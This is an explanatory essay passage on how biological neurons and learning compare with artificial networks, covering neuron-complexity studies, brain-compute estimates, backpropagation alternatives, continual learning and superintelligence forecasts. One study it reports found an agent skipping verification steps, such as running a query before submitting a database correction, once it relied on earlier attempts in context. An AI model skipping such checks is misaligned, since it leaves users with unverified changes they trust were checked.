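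They first tried the method on a much simpler model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires when it crosses a threshold. A single artificial unit that received the last 80 milliseconds of input copied it almost perfectly. None of the fully connected networks they tried could copy the pyramidal cell. They succeeded with a seven-layer temporal convolutional network, with 128 units per layer, which slides its filters along time instead of across an image. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't, this network assigned a higher probability of firing to the former 99.1% of the time.

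Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports the result as five to eight layers, or about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. At an excitatory synapse, AMPA receptors let current in for a few milliseconds whenever neurotransmitter arrives. NMDA receptors also need the voltage around them to be high already, so their effect depends on neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell just as well.

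NMDA receptors can make a dendritic branch sensitive to the order of its inputs. In a simulated branch with nine NMDA synapses, a neural network with four hidden units was enough to predict the voltage at the cell body. One of the four units responded most when the synapses became active in sequence from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

Dendrites do more than pass signals on. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 model that represented a pyramidal cell as a two-layer network, with the dendritic branches as the hidden layer. It also describes dendrites that respond most to inputs just above their threshold and less to stronger ones. Such a dendrite can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together, which no single standard artificial neuron can do.

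### Human neurons

The same laboratory later simulated 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, a preprint of a study published in July 2026). The researchers trained the same three-layer network on every cell, instead of enlarging the network until it succeeded, and measured how poorly it predicted each one. Their index is 0 for a cell the network predicts almost perfectly and 1 for a cell it predicts poorly. Human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22.

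The size of the dendritic tree was the best single predictor of a cell's score. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, human pyramidal cells in the upper layers of the cortex have about 11.6 millimetres of dendrite, compared with 5.5 in rodents. The human cells in the simulation also had denser NMDA receptors that responded more sharply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave all the cells rat synapses, the difference between the species shrank but didn't disappear.

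Because the index is logarithmic, it makes the gap between human and rat cells look larger than it is in practice. The averages correspond to a roughly 99.4% chance for human cells, and 99.7% for rat cells, that the network ranks a millisecond in which the cell fired above one in which it was silent. Errors were about twice as common for human cells, but rare for both.

The university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), presents the result as a challenge to the view that human intelligence comes mainly from the number of neurons and their connections. The experiment can't support that much, because it compared people only with rats. Monkeys and apes might have equally complex neurons, in which case their complexity wouldn't explain what separates people from other primates. A simulated chimpanzee neuron would be a much better comparison.

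### Why depth is a poor measure of a neuron's power

There are several reasons not to follow writers who treat the layer count as a measure of the brain's computing power. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), for example, suggests thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks in themselves, so that simulating a brain would take enormous resources.

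The number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron depends on the design of the model imitating it. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial unit with internal memories that fade at different speeds, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 parameters, whereas the temporal convolutional network had needed about 10 million. The convolutional network keeps no memory between one millisecond and the next, so it has to recompute the cell's state from a long window of past input. Much of its size was therefore due to an architecture poorly suited to the task, and Beniaguev and colleagues had themselves called that size an upper bound.

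Michael London, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the relationship between a network's layers and its complexity is not obvious. A single layer might perform the same computation as several if it were exponentially wider.

A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do anything useful. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what the supercomputer does. A neuron is more useful than a hurricane, but being hard to predict likewise doesn't mean it can do what the network imitating it does. Engineers can train all 10 million of that network's weights to read handwriting or play a game. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, a real cell can adjust only its input synapses, which correspond to the network's first layer, while the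 later layers represent fixed properties of the cell. They propose teaching a single neuron to classify handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for their view, though Paul Christiano, a computer scientist whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

Complex units may still be a good design. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks from units like the one with fading memories and divided a fixed number of parameters between more units and more complex ones. Units of moderate complexity did best at predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters, the best network went from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

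This gives some support to the idea that complexity gave neurons an evolutionary advantage. But these networks were small, and they improved by using parameters better rather than by gaining a new ability. Engineers can also build complex units themselves, as this team did.

Lindsay points out in Quanta Magazine that the experiment compared one model with another. The simulated cell may also leave out important complexities of real neurons.

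### How much computation a brain performs

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made the best-known estimate of the brain's computation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many operations per second would probably be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one, though a better design might need fewer.

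His main method starts from synapses. Each spike that reaches a synapse changes the voltage of the receiving cell, and a computer can represent this change with a few arithmetic operations (FLOP).

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's firing rates are lower than those in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. He bases them partly on energy use. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. His low estimate of the computation per spike is one operation, an addition that represents the change in voltage. His high estimate is 100 operations, which leaves room for complications such as the gradual rise and fall of the current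 at a synapse.

Simulating a brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. If a computer has to recalculate this at every small time step, the neurons can require as much computation as the synapses, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons. The table scales several neuron models up to 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| max(0, z), recalculated every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
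| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks several electrical currents | 10¹⁷ |
| The seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary, so his range for firing was also 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain, and less than 10% likely that it would take more than 10²¹.

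Dendrites are the strongest reason to raise the estimate. He thinks the seven-layer network may indicate hidden complexity, but doesn't consider it strong evidence. The later unit with 8,000 parameters supports his caution. If each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, 10¹¹ such units need about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is still above his range, but less than a thousandth of what the seven-layer network would require.

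There is also an argument that dendrites can't add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one operation and a nonlinear function takes ten. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, raises the total only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more junctions than inputs, which caps the increase at about elevenfold. But this cap assumes that the computer processes every input at every step. Carlsmith counts synaptic operations only when a spike arrives, so recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could raise his estimate for synapses a hundredfold or more.

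Glia and chemical signals probably add less. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith says that each of these mechanisms is slower than ordinary signalling between neurons, less spatially precise, no more common, or less clearly relevant to performing tasks. An essential mechanism can still take little computation to simulate. If each of the brain's 84 billion non-neuronal cells needed 1,000 operations per second, the total would be about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well inside his range. The same reasoning applies to neuromodulators that act over seconds.

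Learning would also add to the compute required. Several experts told Carlsmith to expect the total to roughly double if synapses use something that takes as little compute as backpropagation. One model, in which every synapse holds several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the total by 2 to 30.

Other evidence suggests that matching the brain would take less computation. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer may not need to represent each one. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles, and simulations of this circuit with very different synapse strengths produce nearly the same rhythms.

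Convolutional networks also give a low estimate of the brain's computation. EfficientNet-B2, a CNN that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, needs about 10⁹ operations per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. The visual cortex has perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. This is almost certainly too low, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. Networks that predict the retina's output give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s when scaled up similarly, so the method is not very reliable evidence for either a low or a high estimate.

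Even a 10,000-fold range excludes some views. Because of dendrites and chemistry, the brain may do more computation than a count of its synapses suggests, though possibly all of a kind that computers can perform. The number of years a larger estimate would add to forecasts of AI progress depends on how fast the computation available for training grows.

### Why backpropagation looks implausible in tissue

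Even a brain with very powerful neurons would need a way to decide which synapses to change. Backpropagation does this for artificial networks. For a neuron in a hidden layer, it changes each incoming weight by

Δw = η × x × f′(z) × (v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + … + vₙeₙ)

Here η is the size of the step, x is the input through that weight and f′(z) is the slope of the neuron's nonlinear function. The errors e₁ to eₙ belong to the neurons this neuron feeds, and v₁ to vₙ are the weights of its connections to them. A real synapse could plausibly have access to x and f′(z), because both depend on the two cells it joins. The sum in brackets is the problem, for three reasons.

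First, the errors have to travel backward through the same weights that carried the signals forward. Synapses work in one direction, so a backward path needs separate synapses, and these have no obvious way of copying the strength of the forward ones.

The algorithm also runs in separate phases. It computes the outputs, stores the activity of every neuron, and then sends the errors back without changing that activity. In the cortex, forward and backward signals flow at the same time, and feedback changes the neurons' activity, as the late responses in IT showed.

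Finally, errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. A cell could signal errors by firing above or below a resting rate, but many cortical neurons fire so rarely at rest that their rate can't fall much further.

Weight sharing adds to the problem. In a CNN, backpropagation sums the errors from every position in the image before it changes a filter, and in a transformer it does the same across the words of a text. The cortex would have to learn separate weights at each position.

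A simple alternative is to make small random changes throughout the network, keep them when the result improves, and undo them when it gets worse. Each synapse then needs only one broadcast signal, such as reward. But with billions of synapses changing at once, the signal carries almost no information about any one of them. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist, told Carlsmith that people learn from less data than such a method would need. This is a good reason to look for learning rules that give each neuron its own error signal.

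### Feedback alignment

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces v₁ to vₙ in the formula with random numbers that never change. It works because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones.

A linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output shows how. Suppose the input and target are both 1, both forward weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the random backward weight is −1.

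1. The output is 0, so the error is 1. The backward weight turns this into −1 at the hidden neuron, and the first forward weight falls from 0 to −0.1.
2. The hidden neuron's activity is now −0.1, and the error is still 1. The second forward weight changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−0.1), to −0.01.

The second forward weight now has the same sign as the backward one, so the backward signal pushes the first weight in a useful direction. The product of the two forward weights is positive, and the output starts to rise towards its target.

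Networks trained with feedback alignment recognized handwritten digits about as well as those trained with backpropagation. But in 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Random feedback seems too crude for hard problems in deep networks.

A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation's performance on ImageNet by letting the backward weights learn. One of their methods gives a forward weight and its backward partner the same changes and makes both decay slightly at each step. Because the changes are the same, only the decay affects the difference between the two weights. If the decay is 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps. The brain would still need a way to deliver the same change to two synapses, but neither synapse would need information about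 the other's strength. The need for matching weights now looks like the least serious of the three objections.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began as a theory of perception, in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of another and passes on only the prediction errors. When it is used as a learning rule, some neurons represent values and others represent errors. Once the network is given the correct answer, activity throughout it shifts until the total squared error is as small as possible. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the activity on one side and the error on the other, both of which are available at the synapse.

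In an example adapted from Yuhang Song and colleagues, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell fish. In a minimal network, the sight of the river (1) feeds one hidden neuron, which predicts the sound and the smell. All the weights are 1, so both predictions are 1. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it hears nothing (0) but still smells the fish (1).

Backpropagation calculates an error of −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell, and passes an error of −1 back to the hidden neuron. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron's activity h instead moves to the value that minimises

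(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The three terms are the errors at the hidden neuron, the sound and the smell. At the minimum, h = 2/3 and these errors are −1/3, −2/3 and +1/3 respectively, which differ from those of backpropagation.

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that the two methods nearly agree when the correct answer has only a weak influence on the network. If the errors for sound and smell in the example count for a hundredth as much, the hidden error becomes −0.0098, while backpropagation with the same scaling gives −0.01. In 2020, Beren Millidge and colleagues extended the result to almost any network that engineers train by backpropagation, including convolutional ones. Their version holds every prediction at the value it had before the answer arrived and lets the errors settle. The output errors in the example stay at −1 and 0, and the hidden error settles at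 −1, exactly as in backpropagation.

These results depend on conditions that the common summary, "the brain could do backpropagation", leaves out. Holding the predictions fixed requires remembering the first pass while the errors settle, which brings back much of the problem of separate phases. The activity must also settle before the input changes, and the errors must travel back through matching weights. The mathematics makes something like backpropagation in the brain more plausible, but it isn't evidence that brains do it.

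### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that the difference from backpropagation may be an advantage. Under the principle they call prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have produced, and the synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. Predictive coding does this when nothing holds the predictions fixed.

In the bear's case, backpropagation weakens the link from the river to the hidden neuron, so the bear also expects less smell, even though the smell was there. Predictive coding weakens that link too, but the positive error for the smell strengthens the link from the hidden neuron to the smell, which offsets most of the drop in expected smell. The table shows the results of both methods after one step, with step sizes chosen so that the expected sound falls by the same amount.

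| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| After prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

A network using prospective configuration loses less old knowledge than one using backpropagation for the same amount of new learning. In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration did better than backpropagation in conditions animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, from few examples or in a changing environment. It also reproduced patterns from several earlier learning experiments with people and rats.

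This is the most interesting candidate for a better learning rule in the brain, but it hasn't been proven yet. Most demonstrations used small networks, and a rule can fit existing behavioural data without being the one that produced them. It is also slow on ordinary computers, which must simulate the settling step by step for every example, whereas a physical circuit could settle on its own.

### What animal experiments have found

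Some evidence suggests that the cortex represents signed errors. When a mouse runs through a virtual corridor and the scene suddenly stops moving, some neurons in its visual cortex respond to the mismatch. Rebecca Jordan and Georg Keller reported in 2020 that visual motion and the mouse's running have opposite effects on many neurons in the upper layers. Some of these neurons are suited to signalling more visual motion than expected, and others to signalling less. Two groups of cells could therefore represent positive and negative errors, even though firing rates can't be negative.

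Dendrites may help with the problem of separate phases. In several theories, sensory signals arrive near a pyramidal cell's body while feedback arrives at the far end of its dendrites, so the cell can receive an error without mixing it into its output. Some of the complexity that Beniaguev and colleagues measured may therefore be for learning.

Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT tested this idea in mice in a 2023 preprint. They chose two small groups of neurons and connected them to a display, so that activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the other turned it away. The experimenters therefore knew exactly how each neuron affected the result. As the mice learned, signals in the far dendrites carried information about error and reward, and their sign depended on which group the neuron belonged to. A chemical released to all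 the cells alike couldn't easily produce that pattern. This is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals, which backpropagation and its substitutes all require.

Other experiments suggest that the brain doesn't rely on a single learning rule. In 2025, William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning to press a lever. Synapses on the far dendrites tended to strengthen when their neighbours were active at the same time, while strengthening near the cell body depended more on whether the cell itself fired. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues studied the hippocampus, an area important for memory. They found that one long electrical event in a cell's dendrites can make the cell respond to a particular place from then on. The event strengthens inputs that were active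 several seconds before or after it, so a single experience can be enough to produce this change.

MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026) makes the closest comparison with artificial networks. Researchers recorded from IT in untrained animals and in animals that had learned to identify objects such as elephants and chairs. Activity was broadly similar in both groups, with small but reliable differences. The researchers then trained artificial networks on the same objects by gradient descent. Only some of the networks learned as the animals did. In those, the layer that corresponded to IT changed in much the same way as IT, and most of the learning took place in later layers.

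Learning appears to have similar results in brains and networks, which is encouraging for the comparison between them. But different learning rules that improve performance on the same task could easily produce similar changes in IT, and MIT notes that most researchers consider gradient descent implausible as a direct account of how the brain learns. Showing that the brain does something like backpropagation would require following an error back through several brain areas to the synapses it changed, and none of these experiments did that.

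### Is the brain's rule better or worse?

Forecasters have drawn opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Some think the brain has a better learning rule than backpropagation, which would explain why children need so much less text than language models. AI would stay inefficient until someone discovered that rule. Memories that form after a single experience and the bear's undisturbed sense of smell both fit this view.

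In 2022 Hinton wrote that there was still no convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals backward, and proposed a more brain-like method, the forward-forward algorithm. On the small problems he tried, it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and generalised a little less well. In interviews the following year, he argued that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. The language models of the time contained far more knowledge than any one person has, with at most about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Digital copies of a model can also learn from different data and then combine their changes, which brains can't do.

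These views conflict less than they appear to, because they use different measures of efficiency. The brain has many connections relative to its experience. A person with 100 trillion synapses who lives 63 years, or about 2 billion seconds, has 50,000 synapses for every second of life. The largest version of Qwen3, by contrast, has 235 billion parameters and was trained on about 150 tokens for each one. A good learning rule for the brain would get as much as possible out of each experience, even if it used connections wastefully, while a good rule for a language model would fit as much knowledge as possible into each connection. The brain's rule could therefore be better at learning from limited experience, and backpropagation at storing knowledge in limited connections.

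Hinton's comparison is also a weaker test of the learning rule alone than it sounds, because the models had read vastly more than any person. A test of facts also misses much of what a brain stores, such as how to walk or recognise a voice.

If the brain has a better learning rule, that would be a reason to forecast slower AI progress only if the rule passed Kokotajlo's two-part test. Feedback alignment, predictive coding and prospective configuration are published algorithms that anyone can run, so if the brain uses one of them, engineers already have it. The rule would be a more serious obstacle if it worked well only in hardware that settles physically, as tissue does, or if it depended on a property of synapses that nobody has measured. But if Hinton is right, a forecaster who uses the brain's size as the target for AI is probably setting the target too high.

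## Theories of what artificial networks lack: reward functions and lifelong learning

A learning rule determines how synapses change, but a network also needs an objective. Steven Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone think that much of what evolution gave the brain is a set of objectives. Byrnes also thinks that language models lack the brain's ability to keep building new knowledge. These are probably the strongest theories of a specific difference that could matter to a forecast, but they have only partial support.

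### A learner and its steering

Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions from the genome. It produces innate reactions such as flinching and laughing, and supplies the rewards that train the rest of the brain.

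This arrangement doesn't obviously explain why people care about many things that didn't exist when the human brain evolved. In Patel's interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him explain LeCun's theory badly. The genome can't contain a rule about LeCun or podcasts. It also can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them, since those neurons acquire their meaning through experience.

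Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. Marblestone illustrates this with a spider:

1. The superior colliculus, a visual area below the cortex, detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. It has no concept of a spider.
2. Neurons in the hypothalamus trigger a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
3. Neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, receive signals from the cortex and learn to predict the flinch from them, up to a few seconds ahead.
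4. The cortex has its own learned concept of a spider. This was active before earlier flinches, so the predictor comes to respond to it.
5. Someone says "there's a spider on your back". The word activates the concept, and the predictor responds although the person has seen nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the predictor could find the right concept. Suppose it has two inputs, one for "spider" and one for "kitchen", and both weights start at zero. After each event, the weight of each active input changes by half the prediction error.

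| Event | Predicted flinch | Actual flinch | New "spider" weight | New "kitchen" weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more repetitions, the "spider" weight approaches 1 and the "kitchen" weight approaches 0. The genome needs to specify only the reaction and a predictor for it. Marblestone suggests that the brain has similar predictors for many other innate signals, including signals for friendship and social status. These predictors would explain how the brain connects shame to LeCun.

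In this simple version, every conversation about spiders in which the person didn't flinch would weaken the link. Fears do fade with harmless exposure, but people care about their reputations for decades, so a full theory has to explain why some links last.

Some of the developmental evidence fits Byrnes's account. Young monkeys look at faces before their cortex has face areas, as they would if an innate circuit steered what the cortex learns. But other theories could explain this too. Marblestone calls the account "very speculative" and says it is hard to know what the next experiment should be.

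### Many training signals

Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, has a broader hypothesis. Engineers choose a network's architecture, learning algorithm, starting weights and loss function, and he suspects that they have neglected the loss function. They tend to use mathematically simple losses, such as the error in predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have produced many specific ones for different brain areas and stages of development. Together these would work like a curriculum. A brain might first reward looking at faces, then copying sounds, and later winning the approval of other children.

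This hypothesis is consistent with the genome's small size, because a rule for giving rewards can be much shorter than a wiring diagram. It could also explain why children need so little data, since well-timed rewards would direct them to the most useful experiences.

There is some indirect evidence that the choice of training task matters this much. Aw and colleagues' network, trained to fill in missing patches of children's video, learned more from it than an established model did. But that was one general task, unlike a long list of innate rewards, so the result supports Marblestone's emphasis on what a network learns to do more than his guess about how evolution set the brain's tasks.

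If he is right, brains may not need a better learning algorithm than backpropagation. Engineers would have to discover good training signals, which could take a long time. But they already design rewards when they train language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

### Predicting anything from anything

Marblestone also suggests that each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. For example, an area might predict a sight from a sound, a sound from a sight, or a reflex that is about to happen from both. A language model mainly learns to predict the next word from the words before it. It can learn to complete "the quick brown fox ___ ___ the lazy dog", but it isn't directly trained to do this.

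The number of possible predictions grows quickly. For any one prediction, each variable is either known, unknown and to be predicted, or ignored, which gives 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. Leaving out the cases with nothing known or nothing to predict gives

3ⁿ − 2 × 2ⁿ + 1

or 12 predictions for three variables and 57,002 for ten. A brain couldn't practise all of these separately. It would need a model of how the variables go together, from which it could work out whichever answer it needed.

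Patel asks why engineers can't get the same result by hiding random parts of text, sound and video during training. Marblestone replies that this "may be the way". Some researchers think the brain uses a different method of inference, but Marblestone also thinks the cortex may use a crude form of backpropagation and resemble a network trained on several kinds of data. If so, existing training methods may already be close to what the cortex does.

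### Learning with frozen weights

A person's synapses change throughout life, but companies usually freeze a language model's weights when they release it. After that, the model can use new information only through its context window, the text it can take in at one time. That text can include the conversation so far, documents, and notes from earlier sessions. Researchers disagree about whether continual learning, which means continuing to learn from new experience, requires changing the weights.

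*Learning on the Job* (2026) gives three reasons for not updating a model's weights. Updates need expensive training infrastructure, each new version needs fresh safety tests, and training on new material can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The paper's method instead adds an external memory of short written lessons to a frozen model. One model could also use lessons that another had stored.

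Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes and longer contexts help a model keep track of information but don't solve the problem of building new knowledge. In his example, no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a world expert without the twenty years of learning in between. He also expects that human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for a century would develop new sciences and philosophies, and he doubts that language models with frozen weights could do the same.

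### Can a network learn to learn by imitation?

Language models acquire many abilities by imitating human writing, but Byrnes argues that they can't acquire the human ability to learn this way. In his example, a program called a deep Q-network learns to play the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, changing its weights as it goes. A transformer watches the program improve over a million steps and learns to predict its moves. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let the transformer play.

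The transformer may closely imitate the play it was shown, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves and find strategies its teacher had never demonstrated. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes using only temporary activity in a network whose weights are fixed. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the teacher's learning algorithm, but a real one is limited to what a transformer can compute.

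In another thought experiment, Byrnes imagines engineers training a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another. It has to start again from the first layer for every word it produces. A student's synapses, by contrast, change over several weeks, so a page that was gibberish at first becomes readable.

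Readers of the post raised several objections, including that a model can write down its conclusions and read them back, so its reasoning can take far more steps than it has layers. It could write explanations that suit how it processes text, and reinforcement learning could train it to write better ones. Byrnes replies that such notes are just more textbook, which the model must still make sense of from the beginning each time. But a good explanation can greatly reduce the number of steps needed to understand something. Experiments would have to show whether any explanation could reduce them enough, and nobody had run Byrnes's experiment when he proposed it.

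Another reader thinks the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, could in principle keep learning without changing its weights. A third reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network was trained in sessions of only 50 rounds but kept learning until round 100. Byrnes accepts that a much larger version could exist in principle, but doubts that training would ever produce it.

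The most practical reply is that companies can retrain their models. A model could learn from its context for a few months, and engineers could then train the next version on its successful work. Byrnes says that any learning would then come from the code that updates the weights, not from imitation, and he doesn't argue about how well that approach could work. So he could be right about imitation even if AI systems soon learn continually by other means.

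It is also unclear how much continual learning a machine needs. The reader who defended written notes argues that AI research has many promising ideas that don't require a new field as deep as linear algebra. A model that already knows the relevant mathematics and programming might automate much of this research with only modest learning on the job.

### Continual learning in late 2026

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Experiments published since June 2026 show useful progress, but none clearly fulfils the prediction.

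*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models improve over a series of related tasks. In one series, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. If it learns the layout early, it needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model learned becomes wrong.

To separate learning from existing ability, they ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

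gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, reached 25.4%. The same model with a notepad reached 18.2%, and dedicated memory systems also did worse than keeping the full history. Models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better.

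In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared learning through context with learning through weights. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain came from earlier tasks.

| What the model carried forward | Average success |
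|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights updated by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Earlier successful attempts, kept in context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Keeping earlier attempts in context helped the model find its way around, but the model also began to skip checks, such as running a query before submitting a database correction. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. The improvement from context is good evidence that a frozen model can learn a new workplace. But learning where things are is closer to what Byrnes calls information than to building a new field of knowledge.

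Context did much worse when the tasks had little in common. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on sequences that included tool use, financial questions and biology. One method that rewrote the model's instructions improved financial accuracy by almost 40%, then lost nearly all the gain after moving to biology. Methods that trained the model partly on its own earlier outputs kept old skills better but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning replaced facts best, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

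Forgetting remains a problem when researchers write facts into the weights one batch after another. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), rehearsing old material raised a model's retention of the first batch after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. Even with rehearsal, the model recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% when it learned them together. Its score on one general benchmark also fell by 13.7 percentage points over a full cycle of six batches. A model may also store a fact without being able to apply it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models used new facts better after seeing them in varied examples than after strict repetition.

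Another approach lets models edit weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a 27-billion-parameter model examined its own failures in mathematics. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of space, and weakened that pattern in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra raised a much smaller model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing about 0.016% of the smaller model's weights.

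The educational technologist Stephen Downes, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), thinks people may come to see Fan's paper as a major turning point. The edits show that a model can improve itself without ordinary training, but neither result shows a model learning a subject that was new to it. Fan's model mostly removed an obstacle to finishing its answers, and the edit to the other model was so small that it probably brought out skills the model already had.

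Some researchers want to start from a different design. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn constantly from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an episode of the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Even a complete cure would solve only part of the problem Byrnes describes, because a network can remember everything it has learned and still fail to invent anything new.

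### How a missing method could speed things up

Byrnes thinks brains use a method engineers haven't found, but he doesn't share the common assumption that powerful AI must therefore be far off. He expects a more brain-like method, rather than language models, to reach superintelligence, possibly very suddenly. Superintelligence here means AI that can work things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

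Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain, whose learning method has to be simple enough for a small genome to specify. Evolution also had little time to change that method after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, located mainly in the cortex, that nobody yet understands. His inference depends on the cortex using much the same method throughout, which experiments support better for sensory areas than for those involved in planning.

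He guesses that the new method could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card. Once it did anything that looked like general intelligence, researchers might need no more than 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. That would take at most two years, and perhaps almost no time. Since powerful chips would already be everywhere, nobody would need to build new data centres first.

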